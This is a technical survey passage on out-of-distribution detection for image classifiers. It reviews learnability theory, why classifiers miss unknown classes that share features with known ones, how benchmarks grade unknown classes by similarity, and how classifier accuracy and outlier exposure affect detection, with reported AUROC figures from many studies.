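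These worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm that works for every possible unknown class, but detecting frogs with a classifier trained on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes doesn't require one. Fang and colleagues also show that, for detectors built on fully connected networks, problems without overlap are learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that isn't very reassuring. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images, and learnability only guarantees success as the training data grow without limit. More usefully, Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when the ID and OOD images clearly differ in both content and style, as in far-OOD tests. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) adapts the theory to the commonly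 used evaluation measures, and again gives both impossibility theorems and practical conditions under which detection is learnable.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the number of training examples needed may differ from problem to problem. Even then, a lack of overlap between the ID and OOD distributions does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some fixed distance $\tau$ separates all known inputs from all unknown ones. In effect, the algorithm accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never misses an unknown input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the region of known inputs. Detection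 is also learnable without the gap if either the ID or the OOD distribution has a sufficiently smooth density.

A narrow gap between known and unknown classes increases the number of training examples needed. The examples have to cover the region of known inputs with balls of radius $\tau$, and halving $\tau$ multiplies the number of balls by roughly $2^n$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 4 in two dimensions and about 1,000 in ten. Unknown classes close to the training data are therefore harder to detect even when they don't overlap with the known classes.

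Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than the pessimistic theorems imply because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap, and because typical training samples are more favorable than the worst ones. They note that the gap may exist in the features of a suitably trained network rather than in the raw images, in which case it depends on what the network has learned.

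### Features the classifier never learned

People seldom confuse dogs with cats, so overlap between the two classes is a poor explanation for why a detector does. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of the known test images correctly. When they added dogs as the unknown class, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur and legs, which dogs also have, so it need not learn features that distinguish cats from dogs.

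They also trained LeNet-5, a small and much older network, to tell automobiles from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence as it had for real trucks. This kind of failure can therefore happen even when the classes look very different to people.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, try to define exactly which differences a trained classifier can detect. In the simplest case, the inputs of each class are normally distributed around a centre $\mu_i$, and the classifier is linear. The semantic difference space is the set of directions in which the class centres differ:

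$$S = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\; \dots,\; \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

They call everything at right angles to it the covariate space. Under mild assumptions about training, the classifier's weights shrink to zero in the covariate space, so changes there no longer affect the output. If an unknown class differs from a known one only in those directions, the classifier gives both the same distribution of outputs, however far apart the two classes are.

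With $k$ classes, $S$ has at most $k-1$ dimensions. With two classes it has only one, so the classifier reduces every input to a position along a line. LeNet-5 isn't linear, but the linear case suggests how a dog can end up among the trucks. Training on automobiles and trucks does little to make the network learn a direction along which dogs would stand out.

A small experiment by Long and colleagues separates this cause of failure from overlap. They placed four known classes in four dimensions so that their centres differed only in the first two. An unknown class with the same first two coordinates as one of the known classes, but far from it in the other two, got an AUROC of 50.5% with MSP, which is close to chance. The centres of these two classes are about 5.7 standard deviations apart, so their data hardly overlap, and the formula for normal distributions gives a best possible AUROC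 above 99.99%. When they instead moved the unknown class by two standard deviations in the first dimension, MSP reached 78%.

The result is weaker for nonlinear networks. Long and colleagues show that the influence of a covariate direction on the output goes to zero as the training loss does, but they have to assume the inputs are independent and that the network responds at a constant rate within the region considered. They describe this as a conceptual extension, not a full account of how modern networks train.

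### The same images with different labels

If this account is right, relabelling the training images should change which unknowns a network can detect. Long and colleagues tested this with the dog breeds in ImageNet, treating 100 breeds as known and 26 as unknown. They trained one ResNet-50 to distinguish the 100 known breeds. They trained another with those breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 non-dog classes. Both training sets included the same known dogs.

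With merged labels, all fifteen detectors that Long and colleagues tried scored between 50% and 53% at separating new breeds from known ones. With separate breeds, MSP rose from 51.4% to 74.0%, and most of the others also exceeded 70%. The networks with separate breeds were also better at detecting objects that weren't dogs, where MSP scored 95.2%, against 81.1% with merged labels. They explain this by saying that such objects contain nothing that resembles breed information, so they still stand out. This comparison is less controlled than the one between breeds, because only the network with merged labels had to accept 99 other kinds of object as known.

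They found the same pattern with DomainNet, a dataset in which every image has both an object label and a style label, such as painting or clip art. When they trained a network to recognise objects, MSP detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1%. When they trained it on the same images to recognise styles, MSP's AUROC fell to 51.4%.

Long and colleagues conclude that the unknown classes in a test should differ from the known ones in ways that lie inside the semantic difference space. New dog breeds would then be a fair test for an ImageNet classifier but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which learned all dogs as one class. This makes sense for comparing detectors, since a test on which every detector scores 50% can't rank them, but it is less convincing as a definition of what counts as unknown. Someone who needs to catch new breeds with a CIFAR-10 classifier still has a problem, and a test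 that excludes that case would not reveal it.

### Is the difference missing, or does the detector overlook it?

A low Mahalanobis score doesn't prove that a network lacks the relevant features, because the detector might weight them badly. Li and colleagues therefore built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images. Unlike a real detector, it sees examples of the unknowns in advance. They tested it on held-out features from four networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, using three sources of unknowns: ImageNet-OOD (images from other ImageNet classes), a collection of textures, and photographs from the nature site iNaturalist.

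They then split the error of the Mahalanobis detector into parts. If $M$ is its AUROC, $O$ the oracle's, and $B$ the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance when it uses only the most useful directions in the features, then

$$1 - M = \underbrace{(1-O)}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(B-M)}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(O-B)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

To find $B$, they ran a principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it removed nearly all the error that the oracle showed to be avoidable.

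Irrelevant features can make unknowns much harder to detect, as an example with normal distributions shows. Suppose the unknowns lie 3 standard deviations away in one direction and do not differ in 99 others. A detector that uses only the first direction has an AUROC of 98%. The Mahalanobis distance combines the deviations in all 100 directions, and the random variation in the other 99 lowers its AUROC to about 67%.

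The right directions depend on the unknown classes, so nobody can choose them in advance to fix this. In one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for iNaturalist. Large-scale pretraining only slowly reduces the part of the error due to indistinguishable features. On ImageNet-OOD, that part was still over 5% for the largest network Li and colleagues tried.

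The oracle's remaining error may not be irreducible for every feature-based detector, as they claim, because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. Some of the error may also come from mislabelled test images.

Long and colleagues use much the same tool, which they call the OOD separability probe, to judge whether a test set is any good. They train a linear probe on half of the OOD images and an equal number of ID images, and compare its AUROC with those of ordinary detectors. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet they found:

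| Test images | Best of ten detectors | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (new classes similar to the known ones) | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| NINCO (new classes) | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| iNaturalist (new classes, mostly unlike the known ones) | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the known classes) | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet-C (known classes with noise, blur and similar damage) | 86.2% | 98.7% |

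On SSB-hard, the best detector falls 22.8 points short of a perfect score, while the probe falls only 3.2 points short. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing which features to use, rather than from missing features. Long and colleagues consider SSB-hard a promising test because detectors still have a lot of room to improve on it, whereas scores on iNaturalist are already close to the ceiling.

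The ImageNet-C result doesn't fit their theory well. Noise and blur don't change the class, so they should fall in the covariate space and the network should barely respond to them, yet the probe detects them almost every time. Long and colleagues suggest that training introduced unintended factors into the semantic difference space. That may be true, but if the space can include whatever the probe detects, the theory no longer predicts much about large networks. The result is also a reason for caution about SSB-hard, where part of the probe's 96.8% might come from differences in how people collected the photographs.

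### Uncertainty about the label is not uncertainty about membership

*Learning and the Unknown* warns that "uncertain is not unknown". This applies to logit-based scores in general, and Li and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of such scores. A small example shows that the problem does not come from poor training.

A simple example has two equally common known classes on a line, centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 1. The true probability of the class on the right is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$, so confidence depends only on the distance from 0. An unknown class centred at 0, between the known classes, gets low confidence, and MSP detects it with an AUROC of 86%. An unknown class centred at 6 gets higher confidence than almost any known input, and the AUROC is 0.2%, far worse than guessing. The classifier is still perfect, because its probabilities are conditional on the input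 belonging to one of the two known classes. If an input near 6 does belong to one of them, it is almost certainly the one on the right.

Li and colleagues found both kinds of error in ImageNet classifiers. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly unsure. Detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. In the other direction, classifiers were often confident about photographs of striped textures, and all the logit-based detectors were close to guessing on them. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknowns at the threshold that accepts 95% of the known inputs. (This is FPR@95 with ID as the positive class.)

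Better estimates of the network's uncertainty do not obviously help. Bayesian methods and ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right classifier given limited data. This uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the ID training data grow, even though unknown classes still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting unknowns with more training data.

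An "everything else" class helps detect only unknowns that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "everything else". The network classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes.

### Why detectors often work anyway

Li and colleagues concede that detectors based on ordinary classifiers work on many benchmarks. One reason to expect this is that a network usually recognises a class by many features at once, and an unknown object is unlikely to have all of them. A dog may have fur like a cat's but the wrong face, so its logit for "cat" should be lower than that of most real cats. A well-calibrated classifier, one that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, should then give the dog lower confidence.

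Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, because it describes how often the classifier is right on inputs like its training data and doesn't constrain other inputs, as the perfect classifier in the two-class example shows. The argument about many features is stronger, but it depends on the network having learned them. Training on more classes, or on more similar ones, makes that more likely. This would explain why MSP separated animals from four kinds of vehicle fairly well in Neal and colleagues' experiment, while a network trained on only two kinds mistook dogs for trucks. It would also fit Li and colleagues' observation across 54 networks that detection tends to improve with accuracy on the known classes.

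The criticism is right that nothing in a classifier's training guarantees that it will detect unknown classes, but its outputs can still be useful for this despite being trained for a different task. How useful they are depends on the known classes and on how close the unknown classes are to them, and they are least reliable on near-OOD tests.

### Detectors that ignore the labels

Some detectors are trained without class labels, which saves the work of labelling. A network learns a substitute task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and the detector flags inputs whose features are unusual. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such a detector must fail under certain conditions.

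Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The substitute task depends only on $x_1$ and the class labels only on $x_2$. In photographs of faces, for example, $x_1$ might be who the person is and $x_2$ the facial expression. Assume also that training compresses the image into features $z$ that keep what the task needs and discard everything else. Then

$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

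where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The features contain nothing about the expression, so no score computed from them can flag a new one. Choosing the training images by expression doesn't help either, because that choice reveals nothing about $x_1$. The result is called label blindness.

Strict independence and perfect compression are idealisations, and real networks keep some superfluous information. Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate for guessing one variable from another. Yang, Yu and Desell use it to argue that a detector is also unreliable if the features contain only a little information about the label.

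The test for label blindness holds out a random 25% of the classes in a dataset and is repeated three times. It was presented as a new task called adjacent OOD detection, but it is essentially the random class split that open-set researchers already used. The new part is the choice of datasets, whose classes overlap heavily in everything but the label. They cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. In the facial expression dataset, the same face can appear in both the known and the unknown images.

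The table below gives AUROCs. SimCLR trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image, and the SimCLR detector measures the distance to nearby training examples in that network's features. The diffusion detector masks parts of an image and checks how well a generative model can fill them in.

| Dataset | MSP, trained with labels | SimCLR | Rotation task | Diffusion | SimCLR with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns |
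|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 70.8% | 52.0% | 46.1% | 54.7% | 99.7% |
| Cars | 69.2% | 52.5% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 98.1% |
| Dishes | 78.8% | 61.1% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 99.8% |

The SimCLR detector is almost perfect when the unknowns are CIFAR-10 images but close to guessing when they are new expressions or car models. A far-OOD test alone would have missed this weakness. The detectors without labels did better on held-out CIFAR-10 classes than on new expressions or car models, though SimCLR still trailed MSP, 77.6% to 85.3%. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute the better results to SimCLR learning more of the relevant features on CIFAR-10, and to the classes looking less alike.

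Captions used in pretraining can partly make up for missing labels. CLIPN, a detector built on a model pretrained with captioned images, reached up to 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on dishes without training on those datasets, but no more than 58.7% on facial expressions. Captions often name the make of a car, whereas the images captioned "angry" include things like a fist.

Yang, Yu and Desell accept that ignoring labels is reasonable in some settings. A system that only has to detect that a patient is ill can group a new disease with the known ones. A collection of Second World War aircraft can be complete, since nobody will build a new type. But a dataset of diseases compiled today cannot include diseases that appear later, which may look very similar to the known ones.

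In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) ask how much labels help OOD detection. They build a network of images in which two images are more strongly connected the more likely they are to be altered copies of the same photograph. Labels add connections between images of the same class. The researchers derive the features from these connections, then compare how well a linear classifier could separate ID from OOD images with and without labels.

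In the theorem, the benefit of labels grows with the strength of the connections between the unknown and known images, so labels should help most in near-OOD detection. In the paper's example, the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. Without labels, the features of a third breed, the Scottish Fold, are mixed up with theirs, while the features of dogs are separate with or without labels. The theorem compares upper bounds on the error rates with and without labels, not the error rates themselves.

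Du and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, labels for that data raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 89.0%, but the AUROC on house numbers was already 99.96% without them. Those figures come from a linear classifier trained on examples of the test unknowns. When they trained it on unrelated images instead, labels added 12.3 points on CIFAR-10, compared with about 6 points on the far-OOD datasets. Even with labels, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 67.7%.

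## Experiments that vary how close the held-out classes are

If similarity to the training classes makes unknown classes hard to detect, a detector should do worse when closer unknown classes replace distant ones and the classifier stays the same. Experiments mostly confirm this, but they measure closeness in different ways, and a class that is close by one measure isn't always close by another.

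### Ranking unknown classes by similarity

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test the same classifier on both easy and hard unknown classes. The hard classes are those similar to the known classes. The benchmark covers general objects from ImageNet, bird species, car models and aircraft variants.

For ImageNet, the known classes are the standard 1,000. The unknown classes come from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full database with about 11,000 categories. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a tree in which an elephant is a placental, a placental is a mammal and a mammal is a vertebrate. The distance $d(u,k)$ between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. For each candidate class $u$, Vaze and colleagues add up the distances to all the known classes:

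$$D(u) = \sum_{k \in \text{known}} d(u,k)$$

They then sort the candidates by this total and select 1,000 distant classes as the Easy split and 1,000 close ones as the Hard split.

The bird dataset, CUB, has 200 species and labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging the labels within each species gives a matrix $M$ with 200 rows and 312 columns, where each entry is the frequency of one attribute in one species. If $m_i$ is row $i$ scaled to length 1, the similarity of species $i$ and $j$ is

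$$S_{ij} = m_i \cdot m_j$$

Suppose there were only two attributes, and a species had a hooked bill in 90% of its images and a yellow breast in 10%. Its similarity to a species with frequencies of 80% and 20% would be 0.99, and its similarity to one with frequencies of 10% and 90% would be 0.22.

Vaze and colleagues measured the difficulty of an unknown species by its similarity to the known species it most resembles. They drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the set that made the remaining species hardest. They sorted the remaining species into 32 Easy, 34 Medium and 34 Hard, but their main results combine Medium and Hard.

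For aircraft and cars, they used the class names to set the difficulty. A Hard aircraft belongs to the same family as a known one, as the A330-200 and A330-300 do. A Medium aircraft shares only the manufacturer, and an Easy one comes from a manufacturer with no aircraft among the known classes. Hard cars include those that differ from a known car only in the model year.

People usually pretrain bird classifiers on ImageNet, but ImageNet contains some of the same bird classes, so Vaze and colleagues started instead from a network trained without labels on photographs of places.

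### Similar classes matter more than additional classes

The table gives AUROCs for the maximum logit score (MLS) with a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy unknowns | Hard unknowns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 88.3% | 79.3% | 9.0 |
| Cars | 98 | 94.0% | 82.2% | 11.8 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 90.7% | 82.3% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% | 5.9 |

The classifier and the known test images are the same in both columns, so the drop comes from the unknown classes. ARPL, which learns a point representing "everything else" for each class, lost between 5 and 11 points on the same splits, so the drop isn't specific to MLS.

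Average precision on birds also drops from Medium to Hard. It was 67.1% on Easy species, 58.2% on Medium and 47.2% on Hard. Average precision depends on the share of unknowns, but that share is between 24% and 26% in all three splits, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

Scheirer and colleagues' openness measure does not capture this effect because it depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. Both ImageNet splits have 1,000 of each, so their openness is the same, about 18%. Vaze and colleagues also drew unknown classes at random. Increasing the number of these classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

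A large drop was unlikely in that experiment. If every unknown class has the same number of test images, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the individual classes, and adding more classes at random hardly changes that average. The result still shows that openness is a poor measure of difficulty for a given classifier. The same reasoning doesn't apply to changing the number of *training* classes, because that also changes what the classifier learns.

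### The same dataset or another one

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) compared held-out classes with unknowns from another dataset. They trained one ResNet-18 on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and another on 217 of the 434 classes in Places, a scene dataset. They tested each network on random noise, on images from the other dataset and on the held-out half of its own dataset, after removing the 18 classes that the datasets share. Each test used 10,000 known and 10,000 unknown images. They tuned the detectors on noise, so none of the settings came from held-out classes.

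| Score | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: other dataset | ImageNet: held-out classes | Places: noise | Places: other dataset | Places: held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 97.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| ODIN | 100.0% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.6% | 59.2% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

With MSP, held-out classes were harder to detect than images from the other dataset, but only by 3.8 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on Places. The choice of known classes mattered much more. MSP did far worse on Places than on ImageNet with all three kinds of unknowns, and the Places network labelled only 55% of the known images correctly, compared with 78% for the ImageNet network.

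Roady and colleagues tried six scores with three ways of training the network, on both datasets. Held-out classes were harder to detect than the other dataset in 25 of these 36 combinations, but easier in all six that used the Mahalanobis distance.

Random noise can also be hard to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Vaze and colleagues measured an MLS AUROC of 83.3% on house numbers and 77.7% on CIFAR-10, but only 73.5% on noise. A second, stronger network also did worse on noise than on CIFAR-10. Noise looks nothing like a photograph of an animal to a person, but the network may still produce large logits for it.

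### Measuring closeness by confusion

WordNet distances and bird attributes reflect how people describe classes. Winkens and colleagues instead measure how easily a network confuses them, using what they call the confusion log probability (CLP). They train five ResNet-34 classifiers on the known and unknown classes together, with a label for every class. They then show these classifiers test images of the unknown classes and average the five probabilities for each label:

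$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \hat{p}_j(k \mid x)$$

The CLP of a set of unknown images $\mathcal{D}$ is the logarithm of the average probability that the classifiers assign to the known classes:

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{k \in \text{known}} c_k(x)\right)$$

If the classifiers assign an average probability of 0.2 to the known classes, the CLP is $\log 0.2 \approx -1.6$, and if the average is 0.001, it is $\log 0.001 \approx -6.9$. Values closer to zero mean the unknowns are nearer to the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, leopards have a CLP of −1.93, a probability of about 15%, and oak trees have −5.34, or about 0.5%. This makes sense because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but no plants.

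The table shows the range of CLP across the unknown classes in three common tests, with AUROCs for MSP and for the detector that Winkens and colleagues developed.

| Known | Unknown | CLP of the unknown classes | MSP | Winkens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | −12.1 to −7.6 | 89.9% | 99.5% |

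Swapping the known and unknown datasets changes the result. When CIFAR-10 is the known dataset, some of the unknown CIFAR-100 classes are very close to it and others are very distant, so a single AUROC mixes near-OOD and far-OOD detection. By this measure, some CIFAR-100 classes are closer to CIFAR-10 than any CIFAR-10 class is to CIFAR-100, but the test is easier overall because so many of the others are far away.

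Winkens and colleagues' detector adds contrastive training. The network learns to match altered copies of an image, as in SimCLR, which encourages it to learn features that the class labels don't require. This helped most with the unknown classes closest to the training data, with a gain of 18 points where the CLP was between −5 and 0. Without contrastive training, the network did worse than guessing on some close classes. Even with contrastive training, pickup trucks and buses remained hard to tell from the known automobiles and trucks.

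The CLP requires labelled examples of the unknowns, so it is useful for designing tests but not for detecting unknowns in practice. It can also underestimate how difficult a class is. Networks trained on both cats and dogs can learn to separate them fairly well, which would give a low CLP, but the network that Li and colleagues trained without dogs could barely separate the two.

### Tests fitted to a single model

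Difficulty can also be measured on the model being tested. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) starts with the ImageNet categories outside the standard 1,000. It removes duplicates, categories that are broader or narrower than a known class (such as "bear" when "brown bear" is known), and categories that commonly appear in the same picture as a known class (such as pool tables when pool balls are known).

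They use 150 images of each remaining class to estimate its difficulty and another 50 for the test. The severity of class $y$ is the average confidence $\kappa$ of classifier $f$ on the estimation images $E_y$:

$$s(y \mid f,\kappa) = \frac{1}{|E_y|}\sum_{x \in E_y} \kappa(x \mid f)$$

With MSP as the confidence score, an unknown class that gets an average confidence of 0.9 is harder to detect than one that gets 0.3. Galil and colleagues sort the unknown classes by average confidence and form eleven overlapping groups of 1,000 classes each, from severity level 0 (lowest confidence) to level 10 (highest).

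They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers. For every classifier, the AUROC fell as the severity rose, largely because of how they built the levels. The drop to nearly 50% at level 10 is more informative, because it means that each classifier has about a thousand unknown classes that MSP can barely distinguish from the known ones.

These thousand classes differ from one classifier to another. Most unknown classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so a class that is hard for one can be easy for another. The viceroy butterfly is an exception. It looks almost identical to the monarch, a known class, except for a black line across its hindwing. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

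This variation is a problem for fixed test sets built using one model. ImageNet-O, an earlier set of hard unknowns, contains images chosen because a ResNet-50 had trouble detecting them. Galil and colleagues found that every other classifier they tested did better on it than the ResNet-50. Since the images were selected for that model's failures, its last place is weak evidence of how well it detects other unknowns.

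Giving each classifier its own test removes this bias but makes comparisons harder, since two classifiers no longer face the same unknowns. Galil and colleagues argue that a comparison is still possible at the highest level. Let $Z$ be the hardest classes for classifier A and $K$ the hardest classes for classifier B, and suppose A has a higher AUROC on $Z$ than B has on $K$. A must do at least as well on $K$ as on $Z$, because $Z$ is its hardest set. Therefore

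$$\text{AUROC}(A,K) \geq \text{AUROC}(A,Z) > \text{AUROC}(B,K)$$

and A is better than B on the same set of classes, $K$.

The argument is valid if average confidence correctly identifies the hardest set, but a classifier can win the tailored comparison and still have the lower average. Suppose A scores 55% on $Z$ and 60% on $K$, while B scores 70% on $Z$ and 52% on $K$. A's hardest set is $Z$ and B's is $K$, so A wins the tailored comparison, 55% to 52%. Yet B has the higher average over the two sets, 61% to 57.5%. A similar argument works for the easiest level, but not for the levels in between. Tailored tests are best for finding where a particular classifier fails. To choose between classifiers, it is safer to test them on the same classes, preferably ones not selected using any of the candidates.

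Galil and colleagues found that the ranking of classifiers usually changed little between adjacent levels, but the rank correlation between levels 0 and 10 was only 0.38. The effect of changing the score also depended on the level. For their best classifier, a vision transformer, replacing MSP with ODIN improved the AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. Results on distant unknowns are therefore a weak guide to which classifier or score will work best on close ones.

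### Does a more accurate classifier detect more unknowns?

Vaze and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress in detecting held-out classes came from better classifiers rather than better detectors. They trained MSP and two versions of ARPL on the usual small datasets and found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and AUROC. Part of this correlation reflects differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy to classify, while both classification and detection are hard on TinyImageNet.

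A better test is to improve one classifier on one dataset. Vaze and colleagues did this with the TinyImageNet splits, each of which has 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Each row of the table adds to the changes in the rows above it. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training and scoring | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Published baseline: 30 epochs, MSP | not given | 57.7% |
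| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| MLS instead of MSP | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random alterations of the images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

Neal and colleagues' published baseline was weak mainly because they had trained it only briefly. Most later papers compared their methods with its published score. The more elaborate version of ARPL had reached 78.2%, well above the old baseline but below the new one. When Vaze and colleagues gave this version the improved training too, its average across the six standard tests was almost identical to that of MLS.

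Higher accuracy doesn't explain every gain in AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6. Switching to 200 epochs raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2.

Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on the length of the feature vector. During training, the network can reduce its loss on images it classifies correctly by making their feature vectors longer, which increases the logits. For images it classifies with low confidence, shorter vectors give a lower loss. Unknown images also tend to get short vectors and therefore small logits. MLS keeps this information about the size of the logits, much of which the softmax discards.

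On ImageNet, where they compared many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for the Hard split and 0.63 for the Easy one. Within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 for both. (A vision transformer that departed from the trend had been pretrained on the unknown classes.)

Later studies with more models found a weaker relationship between accuracy and AUROC. Across the 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, the rank correlation was 0.60 to 0.73 at most levels of severity. Among the most accurate fifth, it was 0.34 to 0.43. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports an inverse relationship on large datasets.

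*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) shows how these findings can fit together. It tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in different ways, using eight OOD datasets that included the Hard split of ImageNet. Among models no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, which is about 76% accurate, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The pattern was the same for near-OOD and far-OOD data. A study will therefore find a positive relationship if it includes many weak classifiers, but may find none if it compares only strong ones.

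Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods raise accuracy but narrow the range of the logits. How much they harm detection may depend on the kind of unknowns. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Mixup lowered the average AUROC of MLS from 94.4% to 86.6% when the known data were CIFAR-10 and the unknowns came from other datasets. On the standard held-out tests, the average hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.7%.

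For MSP, part of the link between accuracy and detection comes from how the AUROC is calculated. Averaged over the 56 networks, MSP separated unknown images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the share of known images in each group. Raising accuracy by ten points would thus add about 2.3 points to the AUROC even if unknown images got the same scores as before. This can't be the whole explanation, because Krumpl and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they counted only the correctly classified images.

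The evidence supports fixing a poorly trained classifier before trying a more complicated detector, but not choosing between two good classifiers by their accuracy.

### Which methods hold up on larger datasets

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every known class the same probability on extra images from outside those classes. Wang and colleagues found that it works extremely well on small datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it raised the average AUROC of MSP on six other datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. It also raised the AUROC on held-out CIFAR-10 classes from 91.8% to 96.3%, but on held-out TinyImageNet classes the AUROC fell from 79.8% to 78.7%.

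They then tried it on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with the extra images coming from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million photographs. These are AUROCs for MLS on the Easy and Hard splits.

| Dataset | No extra images | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
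| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

Apart from a small gain on ImageNet with Places, outlier exposure made detection worse, sometimes by more than 15 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the extra images and the test unknowns. For each unknown test image, they found the nearest extra images in the network's feature space and averaged the distances. Outlier exposure worked less well as this distance grew. The 300,000 extra images they used for CIFAR-10 happened to resemble the unknowns in the small tests, but it is much harder to find images that resemble all the unknowns a large classifier might be given. For example, training a bird classifier with pictures of places may help it reject a picture of a kitchen, but it helps little with a new species of sparrow.

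Roady and colleagues had seen a similar effect. When they trained their ImageNet network on extra images from Places, the AUROC of MSP rose from 82.3% to 91.0% on unknowns from Places, but only from 78.5% to 79.5% on held-out ImageNet classes. When they trained their Places network on extra images from ImageNet, it rose by 25.6 points on unknowns from ImageNet and by 1.1 points on held-out scenes. Testing only on unknowns from the other dataset would have greatly overstated how much the method helped with new classes of the same kind.

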